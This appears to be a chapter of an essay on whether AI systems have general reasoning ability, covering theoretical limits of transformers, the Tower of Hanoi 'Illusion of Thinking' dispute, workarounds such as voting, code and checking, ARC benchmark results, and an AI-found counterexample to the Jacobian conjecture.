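If you track a ball under shuffled cups by writing down its position after each swap, you only ever need the last position and the next swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must process all the swaps within its layers. One shortcut is to combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the cups, and then to combine those rearrangements in pairs until one is left. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the transformer has a fixed number of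 layers, so a long enough sequence of swaps will still need more rounds than it can carry out.

Most computer scientists believe that no shortcut can track five cups in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on earlier proofs that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, when each component can take a vote among its inputs and the number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Tracking five or more cups is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ contains anything outside TC⁰, no transformer can track five cups through any number of swaps without a chain of thought. (With three or four cups, a cleverer shortcut needs only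 a fixed number of layers, so the argument does not apply.)

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought helps, depending on its length. Here *n* is the length of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can do, by standard conjectures |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so it cannot track five cups |
| About log *n* | Little more, and it still cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
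| About *n* | Track the cups, or imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states |
| Up to some power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also some power of *n* |

The proofs of the positive results show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At every step, the transformer writes a token that records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far and attends to the last token that records writing at that position. Because it writes one token per step, *t* tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps of the machine.

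A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can therefore run any reasonably fast algorithm. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist in a slightly idealised transformer, and training may never produce them. The limit is also less strict in practice than it sounds. A hundred rounds of combining swaps in pairs would handle more swaps than anyone could write down, so a model that loses track after thirty swaps has failed to learn this shortcut rather than reached the theoretical limit.

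### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2024 and 2025, companies began to release reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that these models still failed badly at long puzzles. The team used puzzles because models may have seen the questions in mathematics tests during training, and because researchers can lengthen a puzzle without changing its rules. A simulator checked every move.

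Their best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and you have to move the whole stack to the third peg. You may move only one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard method is short:

1. Move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, using this same method.
2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
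3. Move the other discs on top of it, again using this method.

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that reasoned at length with versions that answered directly. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones, and both failed almost every time on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. They also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit. The models failed at about the same size even when the question included the method and they only had to carry it out.

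A small, steady error rate would produce much the same curve, for example if a model got each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. The paper's word "collapse" suggests instead that something in the model breaks at a certain level of complexity.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
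| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the rate seemed to vary with the puzzle. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves without an error, but with twelve it went wrong within 50 moves. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

#### Objections about length and impossible puzzles

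*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days. Lawsen argued that the models were running out of space, or stopping because they expected to. One model had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An early draft included a calculation that the models would run out of space at about seven discs, but it wrongly assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows twelve discs.

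In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the models went wrong long before they ran out of space. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain missing moves, but not why a model puts a large disc on a small one.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

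Lawsen's other main objection, that Shojaee's group had counted models as failing river puzzles that have no solution, was clearly right. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs. Shojaee's group has since dropped these cases, and notes that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, in about 200 moves, but had trouble with five pairs in a boat for three.

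#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to measure the success rate reliably.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded answers written as programs. They wrote that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compared this to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands.

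The two sides drew opposite conclusions, but their evidence is compatible. The models could write the method as a program, and giving them the method did not help. So they seem to have had the method but could not reliably carry out hundreds of its steps in text. People might not do much better if, like the models, they had to keep track of the discs from a list of moves instead of seeing them.

### What each workaround adds

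Engineers and models now get round such limits in four main ways: written steps, repeated attempts, code and other tools, and checking. These methods help with different problems.

Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence and store intermediate results, but it can also lead the model astray. Shojaee's group found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

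Repeated attempts help when a model is sometimes right. If it solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. But a person or program still has to recognise the correct one. When there is no way to check, a common method is to choose the most frequent answer, which works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

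Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a fresh call to a language model, which received only the information needed for that move. They repeated each call until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes, and threw out answers in the wrong format, since a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes too. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

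*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and no voting, a run of a million moves has practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives the whole run a 34 per cent chance of success. A lead of four raises this to 99 per cent. In the experiment, the system made no errors, and Meyerson's group found that fairly small models without long chains of thought were good enough. However, people decided how to divide the puzzle into steps, and the group left open the problem of finding a good division automatically.

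A model can write code for a computer to execute exactly. The computer can repeat a loop a million times without losing its place, so the model only has to get the program right. Other tools make up for limited memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studied a type of network that reads text with a fixed-size memory. With a tool that searched the text for a given pattern, these networks learned to solve logical problems on small graphs and could then solve them on graphs of 1,000 nodes.

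Without tools, language models could do surprisingly badly. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on the 8-puzzle, in which you slide eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. When the researchers listed the legal moves at each turn, which should have made the task easier, no model solved any of the puzzles.

A model also has to call a tool when it needs one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model did a calculation in its chain of thought and confidently gave a wrong answer. The same model without a chain of thought had sent the calculation to a code tool and got it right. In another case, the model reasoned that an online document was out of reach and stopped without searching for it.

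Checking stops one mistake from ruining the steps that follow. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. At move 23, it illegally put disc 5 on top of disc 3. After another 40 moves, its output stated that all the discs were on the last peg, although seven discs take at least 127 moves. A program of a few lines could have detected the mistake at move 23 and prompted the model for another move.

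### ARC and the efficiency of learning

Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi have well-known solutions. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which knowing solutions in advance should not help. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people.

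The test follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. On this view, skill is only the product of intelligence. If one person plays decent chess after ten games and another plays equally well after ten thousand, they have the same skill, but the first learned far more efficiently.

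Chollet's definition is close to Krakauer and colleagues' "more with less", and stricter than the one used here. A machine that could solve almost any new problem, but only after a huge amount of practice, would be intelligent by the definition used here but not very intelligent by Chollet's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on one kind of puzzle may end up measuring talent for that kind of puzzle.

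#### A very small network that revises its answers

The Tiny Recursive Model suggests that this is a real danger. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built it with only two layers and 7 million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly contest based on Chollet's test, gave it the first prize for papers and explains how it works:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a set of numbers that serve as its working notes.
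2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times.

The network does more work in sequence by running the same two layers repeatedly, while a language model does so by writing more words. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and 8 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Those scores were better than those of DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Jolicoeur-Martineau calculated have more than 10,000 times as many weights.

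This is strong evidence against the threshold view, since a far smaller system did better because of how it was organised. But the Tiny Recursive Model learned only to solve grid puzzles. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so it has little intelligence as defined here, however well it does on a test Chollet designed to measure intelligence.

#### Scores in 2026

By early 2026 the best models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the post reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent.

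Later in the year a new OpenAI model scored almost 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two conditions. In the standard condition, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

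| Effort | Own notes only | Earlier work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better at the lowest reasoning setting with its earlier work preserved than at the highest setting with only its notes. So preserving earlier work mattered much more in these games than reasoning for longer before each move.

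Astra also learned efficiently, at least in the number of actions it used. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. With earlier work preserved and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to need much more trial and error than people even once they could finish the games.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added others for fighting and predicting patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened.

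Other teams had already built such checks into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one system, Retrodict, which has to show that a proposed rule would reproduce everything seen so far before it makes another move. Another, Tycho, can build a working model of the game, try to disprove it, and plan with it. In July 2026 Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games, though its builders could study those in advance.

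Measured by cost, AI systems are still inefficient. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost nearly $19,000. That would be more than $139 a game if it had played all 135, but it played only some of them, so the actual figure was higher. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 a game. It plots scores against costs on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. Chollet's definition, however, is based on experience rather than money, and by that standard Astra did better than most people once it had started a game. But its training had given it far more experience beforehand than any person has, and nobody has measured how much of that experience was relevant.

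### New results in mathematics

Mathematics suits these workarounds well because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Computers can check the answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score was 2 per cent at the start of 2025, or 24 per cent counting OpenAI's newly announced o3, and 40.7 per cent at the end of the year.

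In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls forecasting in August 2025 that models would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

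#### The Jacobian conjecture

A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture is simple enough to check by hand. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, two different points that are very close together cannot have the same output. The conjecture was that no two different points anywhere would then have the same output.

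Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last of the three expressions is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

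Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force. For a map of this size, 1,329 separate coefficients have to cancel to make the determinant constant, but each of its three expressions has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

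Mathematicians then worked out why the model's map exists. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression. Three different inputs therefore give the same cubic, but they are far enough apart that a small change to one never turns it into another. Tao showed how to reduce this multiplication to a map from three numbers to three numbers. His account explains why the map works, but not how the model found it.

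#### Gaps that remained

The conjecture is still open for maps in two variables. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes how Claude responded when asked, a couple of days after the counterexample was announced, whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Its training had ended before the discovery, and it answered from what it had learned instead of looking it up.

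Even so, mathematicians had begun to rely on AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4 per cent in April. About 6 per cent credited it with a substantial part of the research.

### Whether workarounds show generality or the lack of it

A defender of the algorithmic view can point out that every workaround is itself an algorithm, including Meyerson's voting rule, the Tiny Recursive Model's loop and a program for the Tower of Hanoi. Combining such algorithms let AI systems solve problems they could not solve before. If general ability were something beyond useful algorithms, adding more of them should not help so much. People also depend on paper and on methods others taught them, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

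Sceptics see the same workarounds as evidence that something is missing. Shojaee and colleagues ask how we can trust a model to coordinate complicated tools if it cannot reliably follow a short list of steps. On this view, a system with general intelligence would have noticed that it was losing track of the discs and changed its approach. Instead, someone else had to divide the task, count the votes or suggest writing a program. Each fix extends the machine to one more kind of problem, much like adding a function to Krakauer's calculator.

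Who devised the workaround matters more than whether the system needed one. Merrill and Sabharwal's results mean that any transformer, however well trained, probably needs written steps or something equivalent for some problems, just as nobody can multiply 20-digit numbers at a glance. Meyerson and colleagues divided up the Tower of Hanoi themselves, so they deserve part of the credit for solving it. Astra worked out its own notation and decided which programs it needed for each game, although engineers gave it somewhere to keep its work and run code. This is much closer to what Steve Faloon did when he started treating digits as running times.

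The sceptics also had a good argument in the spring of 2026, when models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If the models had learned a general way to work out unfamiliar rules, that ability should have carried over at least a little. Astra's later score only weakens this argument, because developers could have trained models on games similar to the public ones. Those had been available for months when many teams were using them to improve their systems.

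The next unfamiliar kind of test should be more informative than any score on current tests. If models do well on their first attempt, using software that nobody designed for that test, and find their own ways round what they can't do directly, it will be hard to deny that they have a general ability made up of procedures. If their scores fall almost to zero on each new kind of test and recover only after engineers have studied it, the sceptics will be right that much of the generality still comes from the engineers.
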